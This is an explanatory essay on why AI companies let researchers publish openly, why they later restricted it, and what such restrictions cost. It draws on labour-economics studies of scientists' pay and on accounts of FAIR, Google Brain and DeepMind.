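# Open publication as a way for AI companies to recruit researchers, and what happened when they restricted it

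## Why do scientists want to publish, and why would a company let them?

Open publication means releasing research methods and results in papers or preprints that anyone can read, use and cite. Universities have long worked this way. In the 2010s, several corporate AI laboratories, including Google Brain, DeepMind and Facebook's research lab FAIR, also made it part of their job offers. Academics who joined could go on publishing much as before while earning industry pay. After 2022, many leading labs restricted what their researchers may release. This affects where researchers work, particularly those in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend and to check that they do. Economics mostly explains why the right to publish attracts staff and why a company might grant it and later take it back, and most of the relevant economics comes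 from industries older than AI.

### How machine learning researchers publish

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing behind current AI systems, publish mainly through preprints and conference papers. A preprint is a paper posted on a public server without waiting for review. A conference paper goes through peer review, in which other researchers read and score the submission and the organisers accept or reject it. Conferences have roughly the standing in this field that journals have in most other sciences, but they are slower than preprints. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, set a deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September for its 2026 meeting in December. Many researchers therefore post a preprint for speed and submit the same work to a conference for peer review. Journals accept papers on a rolling schedule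 outside the conference cycle, as NeurIPS (2026) explained when it gave 88 journal papers a place at that year's meeting.

Acceptance at NeurIPS is valuable because it is scarce. Submissions to the conference's main programme rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). In *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum user, root (2025), relayed the official count of 5,290 acceptances for that year, just under a quarter of submissions.

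A paper also publicly credits the researchers who wrote it. A manager at another company can read a candidate's papers, check which conferences accepted them and count how often other researchers cite them, but cannot see the candidate's code or internal memos. Someone who has spent three years inside a closed lab (one that withholds the methods behind its main models) may have done better work than a candidate who published, yet have nothing to show other employers.

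### Liking science and building a record

Researchers want to publish partly because they enjoy it. Economists use "taste for science" to mean a preference for choosing one's own research questions and publishing the answers, apart from any career gain. The customs of science encourage this taste, since scientists credit a discovery to whoever establishes it first, usually by publishing. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for a labour economics course at MIT, describes the preference as one for dealing with a community of specialists and receiving its recognition.

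Researchers also want to publish because it helps them get their next job. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that researchers prefer organisations that let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because doing so builds their reputation among peers and potential employers. This motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to be open, apart from any wish to advance science. Openness here means doing without trade secrets, and a company can still patent what it publishes. Bostrom's argument is a short aside in a paper mainly about long-run risk, and it rests on reasoning rather than data on AI researchers. It does show that the recruiting case for openness was already explicit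 while the labs were still hiring on those terms.

A biologist who accepts lower pay in order to publish may do so out of love for science or in the hope of a better offer three years later, and the choice itself doesn't show which. Williams notes that the best-known study of this trade-off, the economist Scott Stern's comparison of job offers to biologists, cannot rule out the career motive.

Scientists' reasons for accepting lower pay in exchange for publishing affect how long the employer benefits. Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence* that a firm can keep paying less if its scientists value open disclosure itself. If they are accepting lower pay to advertise themselves, the savings may be temporary, because they may later ask for higher pay or leave.

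Sauermann and Roach also surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists, asking what pay they would require from industrial jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some seemed to regard it as a burden. The abler scientists valued it more and so asked for more money to give it up. A secretive firm can therefore hold down its wage bill by hiring people who do not mind secrecy, but it risks getting weaker researchers. Firms may also start with a favourable pool of applicants, since Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who prefer industry to academia have a weaker taste for science and care more about salary. This is less help to a company trying to hire established professors, who have already chosen academia.

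### What a closed job has to pay

The right to publish is a nonpecuniary benefit, something a worker values in a job apart from pay. Other things equal, a job without this right has to pay more to attract the same person. Extra pay that makes up for a job being less attractive in other ways is called a compensating differential. If a researcher would be equally happy earning $400,000 with the right to publish or $500,000 without it, the differential is $100,000.

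The most useful theory of why scientists accept such a trade concerns a related benefit, control over one's own research. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) model a scientist who must study a problem before knowing which approach to it appeals to them. The practical approach gives the best chance of moving the project towards a product. The other may be more fun or more prestigious, but in the simplest version of the model it does nothing for the product.

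Let R be what the scientist could earn outside research, α the probability that the scientist prefers the practical approach, and z the money that would make up for having to follow the less attractive approach. A university leaves the choice to the scientist, so it can hire at R. A firm always insists on the practical approach, which the scientist finds less attractive with probability 1 − α, so it has to pay R + (1 − α)z. If, to use invented values, R is $100,000, α is one half and z is $200,000, the firm has to pay $200,000 and the university only $100,000.

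In return for the extra pay, the firm gets scientists who all work on the product. Suppose one step remains, p is the chance that a scientist taking the practical approach completes it, and V is the value of the finished product. Insisting on the practical approach adds (1 − α)pV to the expected return and (1 − α)z to the wage, so the firm does better than the university whenever pV is greater than z.

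That test is hard to pass early in a project. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages. If the last nine stages have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success at the first is worth about $10 million, so it matters whether a scientist costs $200,000 or $100,000. At the last stage, wages are trivial compared with the value of the drug, and it matters more that everyone works on the task at hand.

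They then relax the assumption that firms always give orders. 3M and Google, for example, have let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. In the model, a manager must put in effort to learn enough to direct a scientist well, and that effort is not worthwhile when a payoff is far off. As the payoff approaches, managers direct more, and pay rises to compensate for the lost freedom. A corporate AI lab would fit this pattern closely if it ran like a university department while its work was speculative and became stricter once it had a product.

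The model covers the freedom to choose projects rather than the right to publish, but much of the reasoning applies to both. Aghion and colleagues observe that measured pay gaps come from scientists willing to consider both kinds of job. Others may refuse to give up their freedom at any wage, so an employer that offers none cannot hire them. They also argue that a firm cannot commit to leaving scientists alone, because the owner keeps the authority to direct them once they are hired. Universities can make that commitment, which is their purpose in the model. A company's promise to allow publishing is weak for the same reason, since the company can withdraw it when the results become valuable. A candidate who expects this should ask for more money at the start.

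### What else a company gains, and what it loses

Companies also publish for reasons other than cheaper hiring. In *Why do firms publish?*, Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 164 studies and sorted the motives into five groups: access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, intellectual property, reputation, and sales. Recruitment comes up in 33.5% of the studies and outside knowledge in 35.4%. These figures measure how often scholars mention a motive and are little guide to its strength.

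Publishing helps a company gain access to outside knowledge, because academics share data and preliminary findings with people they expect to share in return, and may shut out those who only listen. A published paper can prompt university groups to work on the company's problems at their own expense. A company may also publish to stop others from patenting a finding, since nobody can patent what is already public. In 1994, the drug company Merck disclosed data on human gene sequences, which stopped others from privatising genes that Merck needed for later drugs.

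The most interesting benefit for AI companies may be influence over the field's tools. Rotolo and colleagues list spreading a firm's technical standards among the benefits of publishing, and Bostrom noted in 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had released source code for platforms that others could use to build machine learning systems. If students learn on a company's software and extend its methods, the company can use their improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

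This literature draws heavily on pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and chemicals. Rotolo and colleagues say it offers too little evidence to judge how strong the motives are in other sectors, so the list is more useful as a guide to what to look for in AI than as evidence of which motives exist there.

Publishing can also hurt a firm when competitors learn from its work, a loss known as knowledge leakage. The classic case is Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, whose discoveries of the 1970s frequently ended up at companies such as Apple and Microsoft, though Xerox did well from the laser printer. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) traced which patents cited 800,000 publications by American public companies between 1980 and 2015. They counted a citation from the firm's own patent as internal use and one from a rival's patent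 as a leak. A firm's stock of research added more to its market value when its own patents drew on the work, and less when rivals' patents did. Firms also published less when rivals were more likely to use the results. Over the period, citations by rivals grew faster than citations by the firms themselves.

Arora and colleagues do not claim that leakage caused the firms to cut back. Applying their result to AI requires care for other reasons too. They studied manufacturers, and AI methods often spread without appearing in patents. They also measured research by counting papers, so they cannot distinguish a company that keeps researching in secret from one that has closed its laboratory. Still, the finding is in the expected direction, and it is the best large-scale evidence that leakage is a drawback firms respond to.

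A company does not always lose much by publishing. Copying takes time, as Bostrom points out, so the originator of an idea has a head start even after publishing it. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a new way to reach its own deposits profits from the technique even if every other miner adopts it. Similarly, a company with a lot of computing power and a large existing business might not mind publishing a paper on how to train better models, at least until a competitor has both as well.

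Publishing can also help rivals recruit a company's researchers. Rotolo and colleagues mention that publications help a firm compare its researchers with those elsewhere and identify people it might employ. Rivals can see who wrote the company's papers too, and the researchers whose papers attract the most attention are the ones whose departure would hurt the company most.

### When publication pays

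The firm's decision comes down to a simple condition. It allows publication when

**N × d × w + B > L**

N is the number of researchers the firm employs, and w is the yearly pay a job must offer if it doesn't let them publish. d is the fraction of that pay researchers will give up to publish. B is the yearly value of the firm's other gains from publication, such as contact with outside science and influence over the field's tools. L is the yearly cost of leakage, including the cost of rivals finding staff through their papers. The compensating differential for one researcher is d × w, so the firm saves N × d × w across its payroll.

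To use invented round numbers, a lab with 100 researchers, closed-job pay of $500,000 and a d of 0.2 would save 100 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $10 million a year, by letting them publish. If B is $5 million, the left side is $15 million. While the research is far from any product, L might be only $8 million, so the lab publishes.

Now suppose the work turns into a product with close competitors, and a paper that was once of little use to them would save them a year of effort. L rises to $80 million. The researchers want to publish as much as before, so d is still 0.2 and the left side is still $15 million, far less than L, and the lab stops publishing. Even if the researchers offered to work for nothing in return for the right to publish, which is a d of 1, the left side would reach only $55 million. Higher salaries favor publication, since a fifth of a larger salary is a larger saving, but closed-job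 pay would have to pass $3.75 million before publication paid again. Because the saving can never exceed the payroll, it may not cover the cost of the leak, which can be as large as the market that rivals stand to take.

The condition ignores differences among researchers. Some would refuse a closed job at any wage, so d can't be sensibly defined for them, and the value of being able to hire them has to be included in B. Researchers who publish to advance their careers later demand higher pay, which offsets some of the saving, so N × d × w overstates what the firm keeps.

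It also treats publication as a yes-or-no choice. Bostrom describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and L varies enormously from one paper to the next. A lab can publish a theoretical result that is of little use to competitors and withhold the recipe for its main model. How much the lab still saves on pay depends on what its researchers wanted to publish. Someone who needs a visible record may be content with any good paper, but a researcher whose best work went into the main model can't publish the paper that would have counted most.

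## How much pay will scientists give up for the right to publish?

The example of a lab with 100 researchers used an invented value for d, the share of pay that researchers will give up in order to publish. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers each biologist received and estimated a discount of around 20%, the figure economists still teach. The paper also explained why comparing average salaries at firms that allow publication and firms that don't gives the wrong answer.

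### Why open firms can seem to pay more

Stern starts from two effects that pull pay in opposite directions. A taste for science lowers pay at open firms. But a firm that takes part in open science may also hear of discoveries earlier and get more out of its research, and its scientists may bargain for a share of that gain, which pushes their pay up. In Stern's model, with the letters simplified, a scientist's pay is

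**w = γ × [b + S × (φg − a)]**

γ is the scientist's ability, and S is 1 at an open firm and 0 at a closed one. The other amounts are per unit of ability. b is the value of what the scientist produces at a closed firm, g is the extra output that comes from openness, φ is the share of that extra output the scientist can bargain for, and a is what the scientist would pay to work in the open.

As an invented example, suppose b is $100,000, g is $20,000, φ is one half and a is $30,000. A scientist of ability 1 then earns $100,000 at a closed firm and $80,000 at an open one. A scientist of ability 1.5 earns $150,000 or $120,000. Both would accept 20% less pay to work at the open firm.

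Now suppose the more able scientist joins the open firm and the other joins the closed one. A salary survey would show the open firm paying $120,000 and the closed firm $100,000, so openness would appear to raise pay by 20%. Stern expects this kind of sorting. A small number of very able scientists receive most of the credit for important discoveries, so they have the most to gain from publishing. Their employers also gain more from openness, because outside scientists are more eager to talk to highly able scientists.

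The pay cut is also smaller than what openness is worth to the scientist. In the example, a scientist of ability 1 values openness at $30,000 but gives up only $20,000 in pay, because $10,000 comes back as a share of the firm's extra output. The pay cut therefore measures what the firm saves on wages, and scientists may value publishing more than it suggests.

### Several offers to one biologist

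Biologists finishing a postdoctoral position, the temporary research job that often follows a PhD, may hold several job offers before they accept one. Because these offers go to the same person, differences in ability can't explain the differences in pay. Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists at four American research institutions, at two job fairs and on a website where they posted their CVs. Of the 107 who reported offers, 66 had at least two for research jobs, for a total of 166 offers. Established firms made 40 of these and startups 28, and most of the rest came from medical centres and universities. The average salary offered was about $62,000.

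Stern then estimated an equation of the form

**log(pay) = personal level + θ × P + error**

P is 1 if the job allows publication and 0 if it doesn't. The personal level is a separate constant for each biologist, which economists call a fixed effect. It absorbs whatever makes employers in general willing to pay that person more or less. θ is then roughly the proportional difference in pay between an open and a closed offer to the same person. The 1999 working paper gives these estimates, from 123 offers in the first four rows and 84 in the last:

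| Comparison | θ (standard error) | Pay in open jobs relative to closed |
|---|---|---|
| Across different people | +0.03 (0.18) | 3% higher |
| Within one person's offers | −0.27 (0.11) | 24% lower |
| Within one person, allowing for bonus, stock options and promotion prospects | −0.24 (0.10) | 21% lower |
| Within one person, also allowing for type of employer | −0.18 (0.10) | 16% lower |
| Within one person, without academic offers | −0.14 (0.08) | 13% lower |

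Offers that permit publishing pay about a quarter less than other offers to the same person, as expected from the sorting argument, but the discount seems to disappear when offers to different people are compared. Typical offers varied a great deal from one biologist to another, even though everyone in the sample had a PhD. A biologist at the 25th percentile attracted offers nearly 40% below the median biologist's, and one at the 75th percentile attracted offers nearly 40% above. Differences that large can easily hide a discount of 20%.

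The working paper's abstract puts the pay discount at 25%. The abstract of the 2004 version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* gives no percentage, and the article's estimate seems to be a little lower. Williams quotes a coefficient of −0.19 from the article and reads it as a discount of about 20% (converting the logarithm exactly gives 17%). Ganguli's 2024 lecture slides, *The Supply of Innovators / Immigration & Innovation*, give a range of 20–25%. About 20% is the safer figure to quote for the published study. The working paper's 13% estimate is more relevant to a company that competes mainly with other companies, because it leaves out universities, which differ from firms in many ways besides publishing.

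### How few closed jobs the estimate rests on

Biologists answered the question about publishing for 116 offers, and 91% of those allowed it, leaving only about ten that didn't. The within-person estimates compare offers made to the same biologist, so someone whose offers all allowed publication doesn't help show how pay differs when it isn't allowed. The headline estimate therefore depends on the offers of about ten biologists at most, which makes it imprecise. A rough 95% range for the first within-person estimate runs from a 5% discount to a 38% discount, and for the non-academic estimate from a 26% discount to a slight premium.

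Permission to publish is also hard to separate from the other attractions of a scientific job, because jobs that allow publication tend to offer other freedoms too. Stern also asked whether the biologist could continue an existing research project, how strongly the employer encouraged publication and how good the equipment was. When all of these are included in the same equation, the pay discount for permission alone shrinks to about 6%, with a standard error of 11 points, while the discount for being able to continue a project is about 16%. The data are much better evidence of what scientists give up for the whole package than for publishing alone, and a company that stops its researchers from publishing could still offer some of that package.

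Stern tried to separate a taste for science from career motives. The biologists ranked their offers on pay, freedom to choose projects and likely effect on their careers. Only 16 of the 53 who supplied rankings ranked their best-paid offer first for freedom. After Stern allowed for the career ranking, offers with more freedom still tended to rank lower on pay. This partly answers Williams's objection that career motives could explain the discount. However, rankings of two or three offers are crude, and a biologist may not know how much a paper will matter in five years.

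The method works only if employers are equally serious about all their offers and people with several offers resemble those with one. Williams reports that Stern checked both assumptions for the published article. Accepted and rejected offers looked comparable, and the two groups of candidates seemed to get comparable offers. Stern could not check for drawbacks that the survey didn't ask about. If closed firms also had duller work or less secure jobs, they would have had to pay more for that too, and that extra pay would be wrongly included in the estimated price of publishing.

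### Scientists who would give up publishing for nothing

An average discount of 20% could mean that every scientist would give up about 20% of their pay to publish, or that some would give up nothing and others would refuse, at any salary, a job that didn't allow publishing. Sauermann and Roach could tell these cases apart because their survey of 1,400 junior life scientists measured how much extra pay each respondent would require to take such a job. They call this amount the required premium, to distinguish it from the compensating differential, which is the pay difference that results in the market.

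The later article, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), uses a larger sample of over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. The pay they would want in return for giving up publishing varied enormously. Almost no amount of money would persuade some of them, but over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay.

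That third is hard to reconcile with Stern's result. Only about one in eleven of the offers in Stern's sample barred publication, so if a third of the people heading for industry don't mind, closed firms should be able to fill their jobs from that third without paying a premium. One possible explanation is that Stern's biologists had stayed on for postdoctoral research and probably cared more about science than the PhD candidates most likely to go to industry. This seems likely to matter a good deal, since Roach and Sauermann found a weaker taste for science among students who preferred industry. Closed firms may also have wanted particular people rather than anyone who would come, or the discount may partly reflect other faults in the ten or so closed jobs. The data can't settle which of these matters most.

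Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, a working paper from the smaller survey, reported that more able scientists expect higher pay whether or not they can publish. An open firm therefore still has to pay them more than other scientists, but it avoids the extra premium they would charge a closed firm. It saves nothing on the pay of applicants who don't care about publishing, and may even have to reward them for writing papers.

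The reasons scientists give for publishing also affect how much extra pay they need to give it up. Other things equal, those who value papers mainly for their careers need a smaller premium than those who want to advance knowledge. Sauermann and Roach suggest that this is because pay can more easily replace the career benefits of publishing. If a scientist expects the papers from a job to raise later earnings by $30,000, an employer that bars publication can make up for the loss by offering $30,000 now. So although career-minded scientists may save an open firm money only briefly, a closed firm can compensate them fairly cheaply if it knows roughly what their papers would have earned them. A larger salary doesn't give scientists who publish so that other people can use their results what they wanted from publishing, so they need a larger premium, and some wouldn't accept any amount.

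### Which candidates a closed firm loses

The example below is built from the two ends of the distribution, and the numbers between them have to be invented. Suppose 100 candidates would all accept $100,000 from a firm that lets them publish. Of these, 35 would accept the same pay from a closed firm, 25 would need 10% more, 20 would need 25% more, 12 would need 50% more and 8 would refuse whatever the pay. The closed firm can't tell how much more each candidate would need, so it offers everyone the same premium and hires all who accept.

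| Premium | Candidates hired | Candidates lost | Total pay | Cost of each additional hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 65 | $3.5 million | – |
| 10% | 60 | 40 | $6.6 million | $124,000 |
| 25% | 80 | 20 | $10.0 million | $170,000 |
| 50% | 92 | 8 | $13.8 million | $317,000 |

The last column rises much faster than the premium because a firm that raises its offer to attract a few more people also pays more to everyone who would have come for less. Going from 25% to 50% brings in 12 more people and adds $3.8 million to the payroll, or about $317,000 per added person, although none of them earns more than $150,000.

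The firm's best policy depends on whom it needs. If it has 30 posts and any of the candidates will do, it can offer no premium, and secrecy adds nothing to its pay bill. But better scientists tend to need a higher premium. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates are exceptional, and that 1 of them needs no premium, 2 are in the next group, 3 need 25%, 2 need 50% and 2 refuse. With a 10% premium, the firm can hire 60 of the 100 candidates but only 3 of the exceptional ones. Even with a 50% premium, it loses the 2 who refuse.

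The firm could avoid much of this cost by bargaining with each candidate separately and paying large premiums only to the people it most wants, though this wouldn't recruit the 8 who refuse. Separate bargaining works better when the firm can judge ability in advance and when colleagues don't compare salaries.

### Applying this to AI researchers

There appears to be no estimate of how much pay AI researchers would give up to publish, and no replication of Stern's comparison in any field. Azoulay (2024) still relied on the original in the lecture slides *Open Science as an Economic Institution*, which present Stern's wage regression with 52 people and 121 offers. Any figure for AI researchers is therefore an extrapolation from life scientists in the late 1990s and PhD candidates more than a decade ago.

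The biggest difficulty is that AI researchers can earn far more than the scientists in Stern's study. On an average offer of $62,000, a 24% discount from closed pay comes to a little under $20,000 a year, or perhaps $40,000 after inflation. An AI researcher who could earn $1 million at a closed lab might give up the same 24%, which is $240,000, or the same $40,000, which is 4%. The real figure is probably in between. An extra $40,000 matters less to someone who already earns $1 million, so it should take more money to replace the pleasure of publishing, but there is no particular reason for that amount to rise exactly in proportion to salary. Stern's results hold up whether the equation uses salaries or their logarithms, so they don't show whether the discount is better treated as a fixed sum or a percentage, and the salaries in the study are too low to be a guide to pay at this level.

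Stern's estimates also concern base salary, and they account only for whether a job offered stock options, not for how much the options were worth. At AI companies, shares can make up a large part of pay, and a researcher may accept a closed job because the shares could become very valuable, regardless of how much they want to publish. Similarly, if the closed labs have the most computing power, some researchers will join them without asking for higher pay, and a comparison of salaries would make the right to publish look nearly worthless. This is a serious possibility, because Roach and Sauermann found that students who prefer industry care more about access to resources.

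There is better evidence on how much papers help AI researchers get hired. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. It compared people whose papers were accepted with similar people whose papers got similar scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs.

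If such a move were worth an extra $200,000 a year (an invented figure), a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of making it would be worth $10,000 a year, which is small beside an AI salary. But this figure understates the value of being allowed to publish, because the conference puts even rejected submissions online. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore measured what acceptance adds to a paper that employers could already read, while a researcher at a closed lab may have no public paper at all. On the other hand, the six firms in the study are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, and a few years at a well-known closed lab may now impress employers as much as a good publication record. Researchers who publish mainly for their careers might then ask for very little extra pay to give it up.

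It is also unclear how far people's job choices would match what they say in surveys. A PhD candidate loses nothing by telling a survey that no salary could make up for being unable to publish, and one who would give up publishing for no extra pay has not yet had to look for a second job with no publications. Stern used real job offers, but these show what employers were willing to pay, and the main estimate doesn't use the biologists' decisions about which offers to accept. In a preliminary check of those decisions, biologists who attracted higher offers were somewhat more likely to accept a job that allowed publishing, with a correlation of 0.24.

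Later work by Roach and Sauermann did connect stated preferences to actual jobs, though it looked at working for a startup rather than publishing. They followed more than 2,000 science and engineering PhDs for nearly a decade and compared the graduates' career preferences as students with their first jobs in industry, according to the business school ESMT Berlin (2023). High-ability graduates who joined startups earned roughly 20% less than their peers at established firms. So it is at least plausible that able scientists accept a sizeable pay cut for a kind of work they prefer.

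Given this uncertainty, d for AI researchers could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter. Whether that range matters depends on the cost of leakage. Before the lab in the earlier example had a product, publication paid for itself if d was above 0.06. The 24% discount for biologists is well above that, and a fixed $40,000, which is 8% of the lab's $500,000 salaries, is slightly above it. If the lab's researchers would give up publishing without extra pay, allowing publication would lose the lab money. A good estimate of d for AI researchers would therefore help explain why labs allowed publication when their research was far from any product. It would matter much less for later decisions, because once the lab in the example had a product, no possible d covered the cost of leakage.

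## How did AI labs use publication to hire academics before 2022?

Facebook, Google and OpenAI told researchers they could publish, while Apple forbade it until December 2016. None of these companies seems to have calculated how much the promise saved in pay, but their research leaders explained the promise in interviews and recruiting material. A lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI later made public the emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed what to offer people and why.

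### Facebook AI Research

In 2013, Facebook called Yann LeCun for advice on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. LeCun was a New York University (NYU) professor who had helped invent the field. He later told the NYU Center for Data Science that when Facebook asked whether he would join, he replied that he was happy at NYU, saw himself as an academic in the long term and wouldn't leave New York. He suggested other people instead. He gave the same answer when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called about starting a research lab. Facebook eventually agreed to let him stay in New York and remain an academic. It put the lab's New York office up the street from NYU, and LeCun kept his students, postdocs and teaching. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) quoted his announcement that December, which mentioned the part-time professorship alongside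 the new job.

Publication doesn't come up in this account. LeCun insisted on the university post and the city. But a professor with a university lab has students who need to publish, so he probably couldn't also have worked for a company that kept its research secret.

LeCun was free to organise the new lab, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), as he chose, and he made open research central to it from the start, according to TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020). In Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*, he said the way to attract the best people was to offer ambitious long-term goals, some freedom over their work, and openness about the research. At the time, FAIR had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers, and LeCun said they published nearly everything they did. Fortune (2018) reported that the group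 had about 170 people by July 2018.

In London in late 2016, LeCun said that publishing at FAIR was "a requirement". Shead quoted his reason in *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*, that "the currency of the career as a scientist is the intellectual impact". LeCun said that a company that hires scientists and forbids them to talk about their work will "basically ruin their career". He told TNW in 2020 that the best scientists wouldn't join a company on those terms. LeCun was recruiting when he said these things and had every reason to make FAIR's policy sound indispensable. He had also been recruited himself, as a professor who turned Facebook down before accepting.

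LeCun much later gave some reasons for FAIR to require papers rather than just allow them, in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Research may take many years to affect a product, if it ever does, but citations and conference prizes come sooner, so they give managers something to judge the work by and scientists something to show for it. LeCun and Manyika also discuss how publishing improves quality, since people who know that outside reviewers will read their work tend to use better methods. LeCun had seen ideas in industrial labs come to look amazing as they rose through the hierarchy, because nobody had checked them.

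Requiring researchers to publish may also have made the promise that they could publish easier to believe. Aghion and colleagues argued that a firm can't commit itself to leaving scientists alone. But a lab that judges its staff by their papers can't easily stop the papers without losing its way of judging them. This protection lasts only as long as management wants that kind of research. FAIR later tightened its internal review, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

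When TNW asked LeCun whether he worried about rivals using FAIR's work, he answered, "That's fine." He said Facebook's ability to deploy the lab's technology across its services multiplied the technology's value, and that another company would find it hard to use the same technology to compete directly. Facebook was in the position of Bostrom's mining company, which can publish a digging technique because it owns the deposits. LeCun added that Facebook was never more than a few months ahead of Google in anything. Facebook couldn't yet build the products it wanted because nobody had the science for them, so it gained from anything that sped up the whole field.

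In 2014, FAIR developed the memory network, a design that let a neural network store facts and answer questions about them, while DeepMind was working on a very similar idea. LeCun recalled that after FAIR posted its paper, DeepMind posted its own three days later so as not to lose all the credit. If FAIR had kept its work secret, it would have lost the credit and the idea would still have come out. In the earlier condition for when publication is worthwhile, L (the cost of leakage) was therefore low and B (the firm's gains other than cheaper hiring) was high, so FAIR might have published even if its researchers had not cared about publishing.

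FAIR let professors split their time between the company and their university. Facebook (2018) called this dual affiliation common across the lab and promised researchers the freedom to control their own agenda. Facebook also put its labs near the universities it recruited from, for professors who didn't want to move to California. In 2018, it hired Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington and Abhinav Gupta and Jessica Hodgins of Carnegie Mellon. Critics accused it of draining universities of talent. LeCun told GeekWire that FAIR took only one or two people from each school, hired few of them full-time and wasn't very possessive about intellectual property. It was also giving the universities millions of dollars.

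Letting professors keep their university posts while they worked at a lab made it less risky for them to trust the company, because they could go back if the lab later stopped publishing. It also makes it harder to tell how much publication itself attracted them, because the offer included keeping their old job.

Accounts from recruits are scarcer than accounts from their employers. One is Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), written by someone who had joined six years earlier, when the company was still called Facebook. The post lists openness, along with responsibility and excellence, among the things that first drew the writer there. A company's anniversary post is unlikely to be candid, but this one does come from someone who took the job.

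### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, made much the same offer. On a page inviting people to join, Google advertised research freedom, an open culture and access to Google's scale. A longer version, which ended with a link for applicants, explained that researchers set their own agendas and decided how closely to work with products. Google also used it to report how Brain's papers had done at that year's main conferences, including NIPS (the earlier name of NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML):

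| Conference in 2017 | Brain papers accepted | Brain's acceptance rate | Conference average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS | 23 | 42% | 20% |
| ICML | 19 | 61% | 25% |
| International Conference on Learning Representations | 20 | 56% | 40% |

Strong researchers get papers accepted wherever they work, so these rates may reflect whom Google had hired more than what it did for them. They were still a good advertisement to academics who feared that moving to a company would end their publishing careers, because they showed that Brain's staff did about twice as well as the average author at two of the three conferences.

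Google also offered students the chance to publish. *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research*, by the team's head, Dean (2017), reports that Brain took more than 50 interns a year with the aim of publishing their work, and that about a quarter of Brain's papers in 2017 had an intern among the authors, usually as the main one. Google also ran a one-year residency for people who wanted to learn machine learning research, and the first 27 residents wrote more than 40 papers that top conferences accepted. Miserocchi and colleagues found that an accepted paper helped students and postdocs more than anyone else to get a job at a large technology firm. Google was therefore training people it might want to hire while giving them a credential that its rivals could evaluate just as easily.

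Google Brain published work of great commercial value on these terms. In 2014 three of its researchers published sequence-to-sequence learning, a method for turning one string of words into another, and Google later used the research in its translation service. In 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the neural network design used in large language models.

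*Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a former Brain researcher, gives three reasons for publishing: prestige, the fact that researchers could leave and take what they knew with them, and the hope of speeding up a field from which Google would profit. The researcher wrote the essay in December 2022, while still at Google, and released it after being laid off.

The prestige argument covers more people than the models of pay do. The author says a company that needs several thousand machine learning engineers may do well to fund a handful of famous researchers, because they attract good applicants for the ordinary jobs, most of whom would never write a paper. Some years earlier, the author hadn't considered applying to Apple because it had no presence in machine learning. The value of recruiting people like that belongs in B, since N × d × w covers only the saving on the pay of researchers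 who want to publish. For a company the size of Google, it could easily have been worth more than that saving.

The second reason reduces L, what a lab loses by publishing. L should include only what a rival learns from a paper that it wouldn't have learned otherwise. If the people who know a method can quit and use it elsewhere, leaving it unpublished protects it only for a while.

The third reason is close to LeCun's. Google was one of very few companies with both products that reached a billion people and the computers to train large models, so it could expect to gain from almost any progress in language processing. The essay describes this as peacetime reasoning, which holds while no rival can do the same. The author thought Google had almost certainly abandoned this reasoning once OpenAI allied with Microsoft.

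Brain's researchers don't seem to have felt they were making a sacrifice. The essay puts industrial research pay at about ten times what a university would offer, and the author's own project was machine learning for the sense of smell. This is compatible with Stern's discount of around 20%, which compares open jobs with closed ones. Many recruits would otherwise have worked at a university, so they could earn more in industry and still publish. For some years Google also based researchers' promotions partly on outside recognition of their work, so publishing could raise their pay.

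DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, hired many of its staff from universities and presented itself as half academic. In *Our collaborations with academia to advance the field of AI*, Demis Hassabis (2017), who co-founded and ran the company, called this background a major reason for publishing openly. He counted over 100 peer-reviewed papers, including three in *Nature*. DeepMind had also published 20 papers and given 21 talks at the NIPS conference the month before. Its researchers could keep contributing to academia in their own names, and several held positions at universities including Oxford, Cambridge and MIT. Others taught a master's course at University College London, which probably also helped the company meet students before its competitors did.

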